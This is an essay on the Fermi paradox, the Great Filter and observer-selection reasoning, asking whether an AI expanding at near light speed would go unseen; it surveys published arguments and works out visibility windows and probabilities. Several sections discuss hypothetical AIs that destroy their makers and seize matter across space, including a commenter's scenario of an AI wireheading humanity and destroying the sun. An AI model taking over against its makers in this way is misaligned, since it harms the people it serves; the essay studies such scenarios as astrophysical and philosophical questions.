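# Why a near-light-speed AI expansion would go unseen, and what that does to the argument from a silent sky

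## Background: the silent sky, the Great Filter and observer selection

The Fermi paradox is the apparent conflict between the age and size of our Galaxy, which seem to give other civilizations ample time and room to arise and spread, and the lack of any sign that one has. Scientists have argued about it since the 1970s, and part of the argument concerns artificial intelligence. If an AI from another civilization were spreading through space at almost the speed of light, its light would reach us only a little before it did, and in the places it had already reached there might be nobody left to look at the sky. An empty sky would then be weaker evidence against such AI than it appears. Working out how much weaker requires some astronomy and a theory of how observers should reason about their own existence.

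### The Hart-Tipler argument

The Fermi paradox is wrongly named after the physicist Enrico Fermi. He did ask "where is everybody?" over lunch at Los Alamos in 1950, but he never published on the subject. *The Fermi Paradox is Neither Fermi's Nor a Paradox* (Robert Gray, 2016) revisits letters that three others at the lunch wrote in 1984. None of them remembered Fermi doubting that aliens exist, but one remembered him suggesting that interstellar flight might be impossible or not worth the effort, or that civilizations might not last long enough to manage it.

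The astronomer Michael Hart raised that doubt in *An Explanation for the Absence of Extraterrestrials on Earth* (1975). He started from the observation, which he called Fact A, that there are no intelligent beings from outer space on Earth now. He argued that if there were intelligent beings elsewhere in the Galaxy, they would eventually have developed space travel and colonized the Galaxy, and would be here. Since they are not here, he concluded that they do not exist.

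Hart estimated how long a spacefaring species would take to spread across the Galaxy. If it sends ships at a tenth of the speed of light to the hundred nearest stars, and each new colony sends out ships of its own, the frontier is roughly a sphere whose radius grows at a tenth of light speed. It crosses most of the Galaxy in 650,000 years, or roughly twice that if each colony waits about as long as a voyage takes before launching the next one. The Galaxy is about ten billion years old. If other species exist but have not had time to reach us, the first spacefaring species must have taken some 5,000 periods of two million years to appear, and we must have appeared within one such period of it. Hart thought this too great a coincidence to believe.

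He also tried to rule out other explanations. He did not see fuel as an obstacle, since he estimated that a fusion-powered ship would have to start with only about nine times its own weight in hydrogen. The inhabitants of one system might prefer contemplation to travel, but that preference could explain Fact A only if every civilization in the Galaxy held it throughout its history.

In 1980 the physicist Frank Tipler proposed sending machines instead of colonists. As Gray quotes him, a self-replicating constructor of about human intelligence could explore or colonize the Galaxy in under 300 million years with the rockets of the day. A probe would arrive at a star, build copies of itself from asteroid material, and send the copies on to further stars, so its builders would need to build only one. Tipler's later *Intelligent Life in Cosmology* (2007) put the time at 100 million years with existing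 rockets, which would take 40,000 years to reach even the nearest star, and at a few million years for probes flying at a tenth of light speed. *Fermi's Paradox* (2009) gives a range of one million to one hundred million years for the crossing. Even the longest of these estimates is a small fraction of the Earth's age, which is about 4.5 billion years.

Gray objects that the argument assumes feasible interstellar travel, rapid filling of the Galaxy, an Earth that lies among the colonized worlds, and a colonized state that lasts for many millions of years, none of which is known to be true. He adds that hearing no signals is much weaker evidence than finding nobody here, because radio searches have covered only a small part of the usable spectrum and have usually watched any one spot for minutes. Carl Sagan and William Newman argued in 1983 that colonization would spread slowly outward by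 a kind of diffusion, and later modellers found that such a process can leave large empty pockets, one of which might include Earth.

David Kipping's *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026), which extends the argument from the Galaxy to the whole universe, partly answers the last point. In some of these models, pockets form because settlers pass over worlds that do not suit them, and self-copying machines could presumably use more of those worlds. That seems right, but it does not address Gray's more basic objection that the argument assumes interstellar travel is feasible.

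### The Great Filter

Hart and Tipler concluded that we are alone. The economist Robin Hanson drew a more general conclusion from the same silence in *The Great Filter* (1998). He roughly divides the path from dead matter to lasting life that spreads across the universe into nine steps: a suitable star system, a reproducing molecule such as RNA, simple cells, complex cells, sex, multicellular life, tool-using animals with big brains, our own stage, and finally what he calls a colonization explosion. As far as we can tell, nothing among the billion trillion stars whose past we can see has completed this path. Any given piece of dead matter must therefore be extraordinarily unlikely to complete it, and Hanson calls whatever makes it so unlikely the Great Filter.

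The Great Filter need not be a single barrier. Hanson counted about nine hard biological steps, then added two more, starting with the right sort of planet and not destroying ourselves at the end. If one candidate in a hundred passes each of these eleven steps, the combined odds are one in 10²², which is about as small as he needed to explain the silent sky.

Our prospects depend on whether the hard steps come before or after our present stage. If the filter comes before it, then some earlier step, such as the origin of life or of complex cells, was very unlikely. We would then have few neighbours or none, and our own future could still be open. If the filter comes after it, civilizations like ours are perhaps common but almost all of them fail to spread, so we should expect to fail too.

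This means that finding life elsewhere could be bad news. If simple life once arose on Mars independently of life on Earth, then the early steps are probably easy, and more of the filter must come later, possibly in our future. Hanson drew the same conclusion about radio signals from another civilization, which would be worse news the closer their source. He guessed that most of the filter lies in the biological steps, because we understand those least, but acknowledged "ample room for disagreement".

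### Expansionary AI

Most proposed filters ahead of us are disasters. Hanson considered nuclear war, ecological ruin and a social collapse so severe that nobody is left to rebuild. Such disasters would explain the silence if they destroyed nearly every civilization before it could send out ships.

Some forms of artificial intelligence belong on that list. An AI that killed its makers and then broke down would leave a planet as quiet as a nuclear war would. An *expansionary AI*, by contrast, spreads from its place of origin through space without stopping and takes over the matter it reaches, whether or not its makers wanted this. It may be the worst catastrophe imaginable for its makers, but it would count as a colonization explosion to a distant astronomer, and Hanson expected machine intelligences to be among the colonists. A civilization that such an AI has replaced has failed by its own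 standards, but something that began on its planet has passed the Great Filter. The *visibility objection* is therefore that if civilizations commonly ended that way, we would see the results or would already have been overrun.

The definition leaves out the makers' wishes because an AI could come to expand for several reasons. It might be instructed to, or it might expand in pursuit of a quite different aim. In *On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations* (2020), the physicist S. Jay Olson notes that nearly any goal is easier to achieve with more resources. He adds that restraint requires everyone to agree, whereas a single decision to launch one fast, self-copying craft can start an expansion. Expansion could also begin by accident. *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (Centauri Dreams, 2026) describes harmless survey probes whose programs pick up copying errors over the ages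 until some of their descendants become destroyers.

This form of the hypothesis avoids one old objection to Hart's argument, that aliens might not want to colonize the Galaxy, because an expansionary AI keeps expanding by definition. The open questions are how often such an AI arises, how fast it can travel and what it looks like from outside.

### Past light cones and comoving distance

Light takes time to travel, so we never see the universe as it is today. Sirius is about 8.6 light-years away. We could by now know about an enormous beacon lit there twenty years ago, but not about one lit last year, because its light is still on its way. The first event lies inside our *past light cone*, which contains all past events whose light has had time to reach us, and the second lies outside it. (The name comes from a diagram with time running up the page and space running across it, in which the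 region narrows to a point at the here and now.) Hanson's claim about the silent universe applies only to this region, and he allowed that there may be explosions outside it.

Space expands while light from distant galaxies is in transit, so the distance to those galaxies depends on when it is measured. Two galaxies that are now 100 million light-years apart, and that separate only because the space between them stretches, were 50 million light-years apart when the universe was half its present scale. Their *comoving distance* is 100 million light-years at both dates, because comoving distance removes the stretching and gives every separation at its present-day value. A comoving volume likewise keeps roughly the same galaxies in it as the universe grows, so it is the natural unit for stating how often something happens per region of space.

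The conversion uses the scale factor a(t), which is 1 today and was ½ at the earlier date in the example. Physical distance equals a(t) times comoving distance. For anything that moves outward at speed u through the space around it, Kipping writes the comoving distance χ that it gains per unit of time as

dχ/dt = u / a(t).

Something moving at nearly the speed of light covers almost one comoving light-year per year today, but it covered almost two when the scale factor a was ½. Starting earlier therefore adds more comoving distance than the extra years alone would suggest.

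### Observer selection

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Anthropic Bias* (2002) opens with an example about a fishing net. You catch a hundred fish, all longer than six inches. If smaller fish slip through the mesh, this is no evidence that the pond lacks them, because the way you gathered the data ruled out any other result.

Evidence can be biased because only some people survive to provide it. Bostrom quotes an old story from Francis Bacon about a man whose hosts showed him a temple painting of sailors who had made vows to the gods and survived shipwreck. When they asked whether he now admitted the power of the gods, he asked where they had painted the ones who drowned after their vows.

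A harbourmaster who wants to know how deadly a strait is asks a hundred sailors who have crossed it whether they survived. All of them say yes, as they would whether the strait sank one boat in a hundred or ninety. Because both rates predict the same answers, she cannot use the survey to choose between them, and asking a thousand more survivors would not help. A figure from outside the survey, such as the number of boats that set out, would help.

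The sailor himself has more trouble judging the strait. He knows that he survived, which seems like evidence that the strait is mild, but if he had died, he could not have observed it. Bostrom calls biases of this kind *observation selection effects*. They arise because someone has to exist, in the right place, to have the evidence. Correcting for them requires a rule about what to infer from being an observer, and the two leading rules disagree.

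### SSA and SIA

Under the *Self-Sampling Assumption* (SSA), you reason as if you were a random draw from all the actual observers in some chosen group, called the reference class. The mathematician Olle Haggstrom (2022) writes in *Another presumptuous philosopher* that a follower of SSA first settles how likely each possible world is on ordinary physical grounds, and only then updates on which observer he is. Under the *Self-Indication Assumption* (SIA), you give a hypothesis extra weight in proportion to the number of observers in your situation that it implies.

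A small example shows how they differ. Someone tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, she creates one person, in room 1. If it lands tails, she creates ten people, one in each of rooms 1 to 10. You wake up in one of the rooms, knowing the set-up but unable to see the number on your door. How likely is it that the coin landed tails?

Under SSA, the probability of tails is one half. The coin was fair, and in either world a randomly chosen observer would wake up in a room just as you did, so you have learned nothing about the coin. Under SIA, the probability of tails is 10/11, because tails gets ten times the weight when the tails world contains ten people in your situation and the heads world contains one.

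Now you open the door and see that you are in room 1. Under SSA this is strong evidence for heads, because a random person in the heads world is certain to be in room 1, while a random person in the tails world has only a one in ten chance. The probability of tails drops from 1/2 to 1/11. Under SIA the same tenfold factor cancels the earlier boost to tails, and its probability falls from 10/11 to 1/2.

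Another difficulty with SSA is that its answer can depend on the choice of reference class. Consider a version of the example in which the other nine rooms hold chimpanzees on tails, and you know that you are human. If the reference class includes chimpanzees, being human is surprising on tails, and SSA again gives tails a probability of 1/11. If it includes only humans, the probability stays at 1/2. SIA gives 1/2 either way, because each world contains exactly one human.

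According to Olson, SSA and SIA differ in what they take to be the alternative to your being an observer with this evidence. Under SSA, you would have been another member of the reference class, while under SIA, no observer with this evidence would exist.

Each rule has a consequence that its critics find hard to accept. When applied to birth order, the room-number reasoning becomes the Doomsday argument, in which your being born fairly early in the human series is evidence that the series is short. SIA avoids that result, but when two theories of the universe fit all measurements equally well, it strongly favours the one with vastly more observers in your situation, before anyone has run an experiment to tell them apart.

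## The case that expanding AI would have been noticed

Some astronomers have proposed that AI is the Great Filter, and that the sky is silent because civilizations keep building machines that end them. In a paper covered by Centauri Dreams, Michael Garrett of the Jodrell Bank Centre for Astrophysics explores how advanced AI might limit the lifetime of any technological civilization.

The visibility objection is a reply to claims of this kind. Hanson made it in a parenthetical remark while urging readers to take future disasters seriously: "this disaster can't be an unfriendly super-AI, because that should be visible". Gregory Lewis, posting on the forum LessWrong as Thrasymachus, developed the remark into a full argument in *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* (2012). UFAI stands for "unfriendly AI", an AI whose goals give no weight to its makers' welfare.

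### Lewis's argument

Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. A Great Filter keeps almost all matter from becoming lasting life that expands through space.
2. An unfriendly AI would replace its makers as the dominant force on their planet.
3. It would then spread through space in pursuit of its goals, so it would itself be a case of expanding, lasting life.
4. If many civilizations had reached our stage and produced such an AI, we would either see the AIs spreading or see nothing at all, because one of them would have wiped us out.
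5. We see none, and none has wiped us out.

Lewis concludes that the destruction of civilizations like ours by unfriendly AI cannot be the main component of the Great Filter.

The third premise is the easiest to doubt, because an AI might destroy its makers and then never expand into space. One commenter on Lewis's post imagined an AI instructed to make everyone on Earth as happy as possible for as long as the sun lasts. It wires everyone's brain for permanent pleasure, works out how to blow up the sun, and shuts down with its task complete. Another commenter replied that an AI trying to maximize its chance of success would send out probes anyway, in case the sun-destroyer failed or aliens revived the sun.

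In *Rare AI and the Fermi Paradox*, the Earth scientist Craig Walton defends the premise that AI would expand. He is answering Martin Rees and Mario Livio, who suggested in 2024 that it need not, because natural selection will not shape it. Walton argues that selection acts on anything that copies itself with errors. An AI could not keep all its copies identical across a galaxy, because signals take thousands of years to arrive and each copy has to adapt to local materials. But selection can favour machines that spread well only once machines have begun copying themselves, so this argument does not explain why the first one would start.

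Walton's other point seems stronger. For AI to explain the silence in the way Rees and Livio suggest, it would have to be aggressive enough to kill its makers and then lose all interest in expansion, every time, which he finds contrived. He thinks that either these events destroy the machines along with their makers or we are the first in the Galaxy to get this far, and that the evidence from planetary science favours the second.

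### Why the two fears pull against each other

Lewis later added a stronger claim to his post. He wrote that the more confident you are that the filter lies ahead of us, the less you should fear unfriendly AI as a major threat to our existence. If you are instead confident that unfriendly AI is the main threat, he argued, you should think most of the filter is behind us.

Suppose a region of space has produced N *human-stage civilizations*, meaning civilizations at about our level of technology that have not begun to expand through space. Let q, the *expansion fraction*, be the share of them that give rise to something that does expand, AI included. The region then produces about N × q expansions. If we would notice even one, and we have seen none, N × q is unlikely to be much more than 1. With a million civilizations, q should be no more than a few in a million, but with only one or two,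 q could be almost anything.

How much the silence should lower your estimate of the danger from AI therefore depends on what you believed beforehand. Suppose you start out thinking human-stage civilizations are equally likely to be common or rare and, independently, q is equally likely to be high or negligible. Each of the four combinations then has a probability of 1/4. Taken at face value, the silence rules out the combination of common civilizations and a high q. The other three are left at 1/3 each, so the probability that q is high falls from 1/2 to 1/3. If you had started out 99% sure that civilizations were rare, it would have fallen only from 50% to about 49.7%.

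Lewis saw this limit. He wrote that a planet might have a one in a googol (10¹⁰⁰) chance of producing intelligent life, which might then have a one in ten chance of getting safely through the creation of superhuman AI. The sky would be silent, and we would still have a nine in ten chance of failing. He nevertheless thought the silence was substantial evidence against attributing so much of the danger to AI. That is right only for someone who already assigned a significant probability to civilizations being common.

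People who worried about AI did not necessarily disagree with him. One commenter wrote that the standard belief at the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of AI, had always been that unfriendly AI makes the puzzle of the Great Filter worse. The commenter suspected that some hidden factor makes civilizations rare.

James Miller (2018), in *When two existential risks are better than one*, calls the two dangers "anti-correlated" and models someone who has evidence for both but knows that at most one can be real. Miller finds that this person should possibly be more optimistic about humanity's survival than someone with convincing evidence for only one. A possible explanation for this counterintuitive result is that some of the evidence must be misleading, and whatever made it misleading may also have made the rest look stronger than it is.

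### Grace, Armstrong and a recent restatement

Katja Grace made the central point two years before Lewis. *Light cone eating AI explosions are not filters* (2010) describes two kinds of catastrophe that cannot account for any of the Great Filter. The first kind, such as a collapse of space itself, is too big: if one had stopped other civilizations in the past, it would have removed us too. The second kind destroys humans, or much of what humans value, without preventing space colonization. Grace puts superintelligent AI in the second group, since it would presumably be better than humans at colonizing space.

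In *SIA says AI is no big threat*, she argues that if we are about to create an AI that takes over much of the reachable universe, then the whole filter lies behind us, and we are the first civilization in roughly our past light cone to get this far. Otherwise, she writes, "our part of the universe would already be optimized". She had argued in *SIA doomsday* (2010) that SIA favours a filter ahead of us, and the same reasoning makes a future AI explosion much less likely. Under SSA, she thinks the likelihood of an explosion depends on whether the reference class includes AIs, and is higher if they are left out.

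In *The Great Filter is early, or AI is hard* (2014), Stuart Armstrong argued that a civilization with AI could easily colonize the universe, so the filter must strike before that point. He concluded that if AI is easy to build, we are already close to it, so the filter must be behind us. Armstrong does not need Lewis's premise that the AI destroys its makers, because an AI that served them well could colonize the universe just as easily. His two options, an early filter or hard AI, are not quite exhaustive. Something might regularly destroy civilizations shortly before they build AI, or interstellar travel might be far harder than he assumes.

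A recent LessWrong post, *Why I am not too worried about AIpocalypse*, argues that the silent sky is a reason to worry less about AI. It makes the Copernican assumption that humanity is nothing special. If an AI could take over the Earth and keep growing, the same should have happened in countless other places, and we should see stars suddenly brighten, dim or disappear. We do not, so the post concludes that some limit, perhaps self-annihilation, stops this growth before it becomes visible from afar.

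A commenter on that post objected that the silence counts just as much against civilizations that survived their AI and then expanded. We see no sign of those either, so we cannot conclude from the silence that AI is the part that fails. The commenter thought we should instead give up the Copernican assumption and accept that our star system is unusual. That seems right, or at least as reasonable as the post's own conclusion. Because the post assumes that N is large, only a small q can explain the silence.

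### Not seeing an AI and not being displaced by one

In his opening summary, Lewis writes that we do not observe an unfriendly AI and adds in brackets that we "have not been wiped out by" one. These are separate pieces of evidence, and much of the argument depends on the one in brackets.

Suppose an AI set out from a planet 50,000 light-years away, on the far side of the Galaxy, and expanded at half the speed of light. Light from its departure would take 50,000 years to reach us, and its *expansion front*, the outer surface of the region it has reached, would take 100,000. We would therefore see it approaching today only if it set out between 50,000 and 100,000 years ago. If it could have set out at any time in the last five billion years, that is one part in 100,000 of the possible dates. Nearly all the other dates are earlier, and for those the front would already have passed through the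 solar system. Even at 1% of light speed, we would see it approaching for only about one date in a thousand.

An empty sky is stronger evidence against an AI that started farther away. If the AI started a billion light-years away, and if we ignore the expansion of space, its light takes one billion years to reach us and its front takes two. For a fifth of the same five billion years of possible start dates, we would see the AI now, and for three-fifths it would already have arrived. Seeing nothing in the sky is then real evidence against such an AI, but the fact that we haven't been overrun is still stronger evidence.

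This is a problem for the objection because only observers who have not been displaced can make the second observation. Overrunning a planet may involve *displacement*, which means removing its native observers or preventing them from ever evolving. If it does, everyone who checks whether an AI has displaced them will find that none has, however common such AIs are. One commenter on Lewis's post compared the objection to arguing that giant asteroids cannot be the Great Filter because we do not see any wiping us out.

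Grace's category of disasters that are too big raises the same difficulty. She is right that they cannot explain why other civilizations failed while ours survived. But our survival may be weak evidence about how often such disasters happen. If an AI arrives soon after the light that would reveal it, it is a disaster of this kind for the people in its path, even though Grace puts AI in the other category.

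If an expanding AI has not yet arrived, the observers in front of it still exist and could see it if its light had reached them, so an empty sky is some evidence against such an AI. The strength of that evidence depends on how long the AI would be visible before it arrived.

### The concession about speed and the lucky start date

Some people who accept the objection make an exception for an AI that follows closely behind its own light. One of them, commenting on Lewis's post, called this exception "sort of valid" but thought that even 99% of light speed would be too slow and that the AI would have to move "extremely close (implausibly close?)" to the speed of light.

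The speed an expanding AI needs to arrive unnoticed depends on how far away it starts. At 99.9% of light speed, an AI crossing the 100,000 light-years of the Galaxy would arrive only about 100 years after its light. The commenter who proposed this speed guessed that a civilization builds superhuman AI less than 200 years after it becomes detectable, so two civilizations could easily miss each other. Over 100 million light-years, however, the gap at the same speed would be about 100,000 years, so another participant, who liked the general idea, said that 99.9% would not be fast enough.

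Near-light speed answers only the first observation. The objectors also ask why such a fast AI is not already here. The Galaxy contains billions of stars that are billions of years older than the sun, and an AI moving at nearly the speed of light could cross it in about 100,000 years. An AI now on its way to us from elsewhere in the Galaxy must therefore have set out within the last 100,000 years. It would have appeared at almost the same time as modern humans, which is the kind of coincidence that Hart found too great to believe, and a faster AI makes the coincidence greater.

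*Why I am not too worried about AIpocalypse* extends the reply to cover the Local Group, the cluster of galaxies that includes ours. According to the post, the group is 20 million light-years wide and almost ten billion years old, and it contains over a trillion stars, many of them as old as the sun. An expansion front moving at nearly light speed would cross it in a little over 20 million years. The author argues that "we would have been eaten already" unless the expansion began very recently by cosmic standards.

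The reply is strong for an AI from our own Galaxy and fairly strong for one from the Local Group, but it weakens with distance. An AI a billion light-years away could have set out at any time in the last billion years and still be on its way, so it would not take much luck for it not to have reached us yet. The reply also counts start dates early enough that the AI would already have arrived and left nobody here to consider the question. Comparing the paths of light and the expansion front shows how much this matters.

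A more careful version of the reply is based on when we arose rather than when the AI did. One commenter on Lewis's post argued that if intelligent life were common and usually expanded at nearly the speed of light, it would soon have occupied most places where new civilizations could arise. Nearly all civilizations that saw an empty sky would then have existed much earlier in the universe's history than we do. The commenter defending fast expansion agreed that this was a worry, but asked whether we are in fact late.

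## The case that a fast front hides itself from surviving observers

The faster an expansionary AI travels, the less warning it gives, and the fewer surviving civilizations will have seen it coming. Both effects occur because a faster front follows more closely behind its own light.

### The visible window

Suppose an AI sets out from a distance d, and ignore the expansion of space for the moment. Its first light reaches us after a time d/c, where c is the speed of light. Its front, which moves at speed v, reaches us after d/v. We can see it coming only between those two moments, so the *visible window* lasts

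d(1/v − 1/c).

For an AI that starts expanding one billion light-years away, the window between the first light from the expansion reaching us and the front itself reaching us is 1 billion years at half the speed of light, 111 million years at 0.9c, 10 million years at 0.99c and 1 million years at 0.999c.

These windows are short only compared with cosmic time. One million years is about three times as long as our species has existed, and we have had telescopes for a little over four centuries. Astronomers already at work when the first light arrived would have ample time to notice it. To cut their warning to a century, the AI would have to travel within about one part in ten million of light speed, if that is possible at all.

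So a narrow window does little to hide an AI from a civilization that keeps watching, but a civilization's astronomy is unlikely to begin during that window. If civilizations like ours could begin at any time in a span of five billion years, a window of 10 million years would cover only 1/500 of that span.

During the window the front appears to approach faster than it really does. An AI that starts a billion light-years away and moves at 0.9c gets halfway to us after 556 million years. Light from there takes another 500 million years to reach us, so we see the front at the halfway point 1,056 million years after the start. We saw it set out only 56 million years earlier, so it seems to have covered 500 million light-years at nine times the speed of light.

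The general formula comes from the same reasoning. In a time Δt the front gets closer by vΔt, so light from its new position has that much less distance to cover. The two sightings are therefore only Δt(1 − v/c) apart, and the apparent speed of approach is

v / (1 − v/c).

A front moving toward us at half light speed appears to approach at exactly c, and one moving at 0.99c appears to approach at 99c. Nothing actually travels faster than light. Astronomers have known about this effect since the 1960s from studying very fast explosions, and *On the visible size and geometry of aggressively expanding civilizations* (Olson 2015) works out how it would change the way an expanding civilization looks.

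A fast front also looks small, covering less than half the sky even just before it arrives, because we see it as it was when it was much farther away. By Olson's formula, it covers (1 − v/c)/2 of the whole sky at that moment, which is 25% at half light speed, 5% at 0.9c and 0.5% at 0.99c. Half a percent of the sky is still about a thousand times the area of the full moon, so anyone who could tell an occupied galaxy from an untouched one should notice it.

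### Most of what we could see would already be here

The window applies to one AI at one distance. To cover AIs that start anywhere and at any time, we can pick a past date and ask where an AI could have started then.

Suppose, still ignoring cosmic expansion, that an AI began expanding at 0.9c two billion years ago. If it started within two billion light-years of us, its origin is in our past light cone and its light has had time to reach us. If it started within 1.8 billion light-years, its front would have reached us too. Those closer starting points are in our *past arrival cone*, which contains all past events from which a front at speed v would have reached us by now. We could therefore be here to see the AI today only if it started between 1.8 and 2 billion light-years away.

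The shell contains 27% of the larger ball's volume. The smaller ball has 0.9 times the radius, and volume grows with the cube of the radius, so the smaller ball takes up 0.9³ or 73% of the space. For any other past date both radii change by the same factor, so the share stays the same. At every date, the part of the past light cone from which we could see an AI that has not yet reached us is

1 − v³/c³.

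| Speed of the front | Visible window from 1 billion light-years | Apparent speed of approach | Share of the past light cone where an AI could start, be visible now and not yet have arrived |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5c | 1 billion years | 1c | 87.5% |
| 0.9c | 111 million years | 9c | 27% |
| 0.99c | 10 million years | 99c | 3% |
| 0.999c | 1 million years | 999c | 0.3% |

If an AI expands at half the speed of light, the objectors are mostly right. If it had started at a random point in our past light cone, the odds are seven to one that we would still be here and able to see it. At 0.99c, the odds are about 32 to one that it would already have reached us and we would not be here to see it, because the AI could have reached us from nearly every starting point from which its light could have.

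Commenters on Lewis's post had already pointed out that a fast enough AI follows close behind its own light, and Olson's papers calculated the volumes involved. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the same selection effect with a diagram in which the two cones nearly coincide. Hanson and colleagues write that if fast-expanding civilizations had started where we could see them, "they would be here now instead of us".

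Cosmic expansion does not change these shares. Anything moving at speed u gains comoving distance at the rate u/a(t), so the comoving radius of the past light cone at a past date is c times the integral of dt/a(t) from that date until now. The radius of the arrival cone is v times the same integral, so the ratio of the two radii is v/c whatever the history of the expansion. The windows in years do shift somewhat, because the same comoving gap takes longer to close at later dates, when space has stretched more.

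The cancellation requires a front that keeps a constant speed relative to the galaxies around it, but cosmic expansion gradually slows a coasting ship relative to the galaxies it passes. Olson and Ord (2021), in *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations*, expect a front to avoid this problem by having its ships stop at a galaxy, build new ships there and launch them at full speed, so the slowdown never accumulates. They add that the stops are so short compared with the trips between galaxies that the front moves nearly as fast as the ships. Hanson and colleagues compare such a front to an aeroplane, whose speed through the surrounding air depends on its engine and drag, not its takeoff speed.

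### A universe of random origins

So far we have considered only one AI. The visibility objection is about a universe in which civilizations commonly produce them, so we need both the chance that none has reached us and the chance that we see none.

Olson (2015), in *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations*, noticed that fronts that start at random places and grow until they merge have the same geometry as bubbles in a phase transition, where a material suddenly changes from one state to another. Cosmologists had already worked out how quickly such bubbles would fill the early universe, so he adapted their formula. His model does not depend on why a civilization expands. One of the possible causes he lists is an AI accident, in which a self-improving system with a crude goal has no reason to stop at the edge of its galaxy.

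The basic model assumes that origins occur randomly and independently, that every front moves at the same speed, and that a front keeps going until it meets another. The model also lets the rate of origins vary over cosmic history, which Olson writes as αF(t). The function F(t) has a maximum of 1 and roughly follows the formation of Earth-like planets, with a delay of several billion years for intelligent life to evolve. The *origin rate* α sets the overall scale, and nobody knows it to within many orders of magnitude.

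Adding up this rate over the whole past light cone gives the *expected origins* X, the average number of origins we should find there. *Expanding cosmological civilizations on the back of an envelope* (Olson 2018) gives X as about 1,268α, with distances in billions of light-years and times in billions of years. The exact shape of F(t) makes little difference today. When Olson replaced planets of sunlike stars with planets of long-lived red dwarfs, the multiplier changed by less than one percent.

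The chance that a random, independent kind of event happens zero times is exp(−m), where m is the average number of times it happens. With speeds measured so that c = 1, the arrival cone takes up a share v³ of the light cone at every date. It therefore contains Xv³ origins on average, and the chance that no front has reached us is

exp(−Xv³).

The rest of the light cone contains X(1 − v³) origins on average. If no front has reached us, the chance that we also see none is

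exp(−X(1 − v³)).

X includes some origins that could not have happened because an earlier front had already occupied the place. Counting them doesn't make either formula wrong, because a front that starts inside an occupied region can never overtake the older front when both move at the same speed, and so it adds no territory. Counting them would make us overestimate the number of separate visible civilizations, as Olson points out, but not the chance that at least one is visible.

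Suppose X is 10. In Olson's model, this means that even at the peak rate, a region more than 100,000 times the volume of our local supercluster of galaxies produces only one expansionary AI per billion years. If fronts travel at 0.9c, the chance that none has reached a given place is exp(−7.29), or about 0.07%, and observers in such a place have a 6.7% chance of seeing a silent sky. At 0.99c, the chance that no front has arrived falls to about 0.006%, but observers in a place that no front has reached have a 74% chance of seeing a silent sky.

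To see the effect of a front's speed, suppose that a civilization like ours would exist today in a million places scattered across the universe if no front had interfered.

| Speed of the front (X = 10) | Places that no front has reached | Of these, places that see at least one front | Of these, places that see nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5c | 286,505 | 286,460 | 45 |
| 0.9c | 682 | 637 | 45 |
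| 0.99c | 61 | 16 | 45 |

The last column is the same in every row. A place has a silent sky and has not been reached by a front only if there has been no origin in its past light cone, and the chance of that is exp(−X) at any speed. A faster front therefore removes observers who would have seen something, provided it displaces the natives of the places it reaches, but it does not make silent skies more common.

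A faster front makes a silent sky less surprising to the civilizations that survive. At half light speed, 45 out of 286,505 surviving civilizations see nothing, so each of those 45 should suspect that X is much smaller than 10. At 0.99c, only 61 of the million places are left, but 45 of the 61 civilizations there see nothing, so their silent sky is hardly surprising. They can treat the small number of survivors as further evidence against X = 10 only if their own existence counts as evidence, a point on which SSA and SIA differ.

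### How full the universe could be without our seeing it

The origin rate is so uncertain that it helps to remove it from the formulas altogether. Olson does this by writing h for the fraction of the universe that fronts have already reached. The chance that observers in the remaining part see at least one front is then

1 − (1 − h)^(1/v³ − 1).

If fronts have covered half the universe, observers in the other half have a 99% chance of seeing one if the fronts move at half the speed of light, a 23% chance at 0.9c and a 2% chance at 0.99c. If fronts have covered 90% of the universe, the chance at 0.99c is about 7%. These figures hold regardless of when the fronts started or how fast the universe expands, as long as the other assumptions are correct.

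Hanson and colleagues reached a similar result with a different model, in which the chance that an expanding civilization has arisen grows as a power of time. They found that when such civilizations expand at more than about three-quarters of light speed, a newly arisen one is more likely to see no others than to see some. In their simulations, others already control a third to a half of the universe on average when a new one arises. Olson's formula gives a roughly consistent result, with an even chance of seeing a front moving at three-quarters of light speed when 40% of the universe is occupied.

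Since we see no alien-controlled regions, they conclude that civilizations of this kind, if they exist, expand very fast. In their simulations, speeds below about a third of light speed do badly at explaining an empty sky. This inference depends on their assumption that expanding civilizations are common enough to hold much of the universe by now. If such civilizations are extremely rare, the sky could look empty at any expansion speed.

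In other calculations by Olson, the share of our sky that occupied regions should cover falls quickly as expansion speed rises. He set the origin rate by assuming how late humanity arrived compared with similar civilizations. If we arrived two standard deviations later than average, occupied regions should cover 98% of the sky at a tenth of light speed, 21% at half light speed and 0.5% at 0.9c. If we arrived at the average time, they should cover less than 0.02% at 0.9c. Olson (2015), in *Estimates for the number of visible galaxy-spanning civilizations*, ran 81 scenarios with different speeds, arrival times and origin histories. In every scenario with a speed of 0.9c, the average number of visible civilizations was less than one, however far astronomers could look.

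These figures assume that astronomers would notice every front whose light has reached us. If they have searched only part of the sky, finding nothing is even weaker evidence. Olson accounts for this by multiplying the expected number of visible civilizations by the fraction of sky covered. The Sloan Digital Sky Survey, a large map of galaxies, covered about 35% of the sky. Even if a survey of that size could recognize every occupied galaxy in its area, it would have about a 39% chance of finding nothing with X = 10 and a speed of 0.9c, compared with 6.7% for a search of the whole sky.

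A more serious problem is that the argument works only if every common kind of expander is fast. In one scenario, Olson started with a universe of fronts moving at half light speed and added a second kind that moved at only 0.01c but was 100,000 times more common. Occupied regions very soon became visible from almost everywhere. Cutting the speed to a tenth cuts the volume of each region to a thousandth, so slow expanders can be numerous without taking much territory. Many observers therefore survive, and they have many regions to see.

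Olson gives a reason to expect civilizations to expand at similar speeds. Engineers are already studying interstellar probes that would travel at a fifth of light speed, and the resources needed to go faster must become infinite somewhere below light speed. Advanced civilizations should therefore all face roughly the same practical speed limit, and those that want as many resources as possible should expand at close to it. This is plausible for an AI racing others for territory, but less convincing for one that expands by accident or has no reason to hurry. An empty sky is good evidence that such slow AIs are uncommon.

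### Answering the start-date reply

The objectors also argued that even a very fast AI should already be here, unless it set out recently. But if it had set out earlier, there would be nobody on our planet to ask where it was. It makes more sense to look at every place where someone could have asked, as in the table above. With X = 10 and a speed of 0.99c, fronts have already reached 999,939 of the million places. People in the other 61 can truthfully say that any AI heading towards them must have started too late to have arrived yet. They could say this however common or rare such AIs were, just as every sailor in the harbourmaster's survey had survived the strait.

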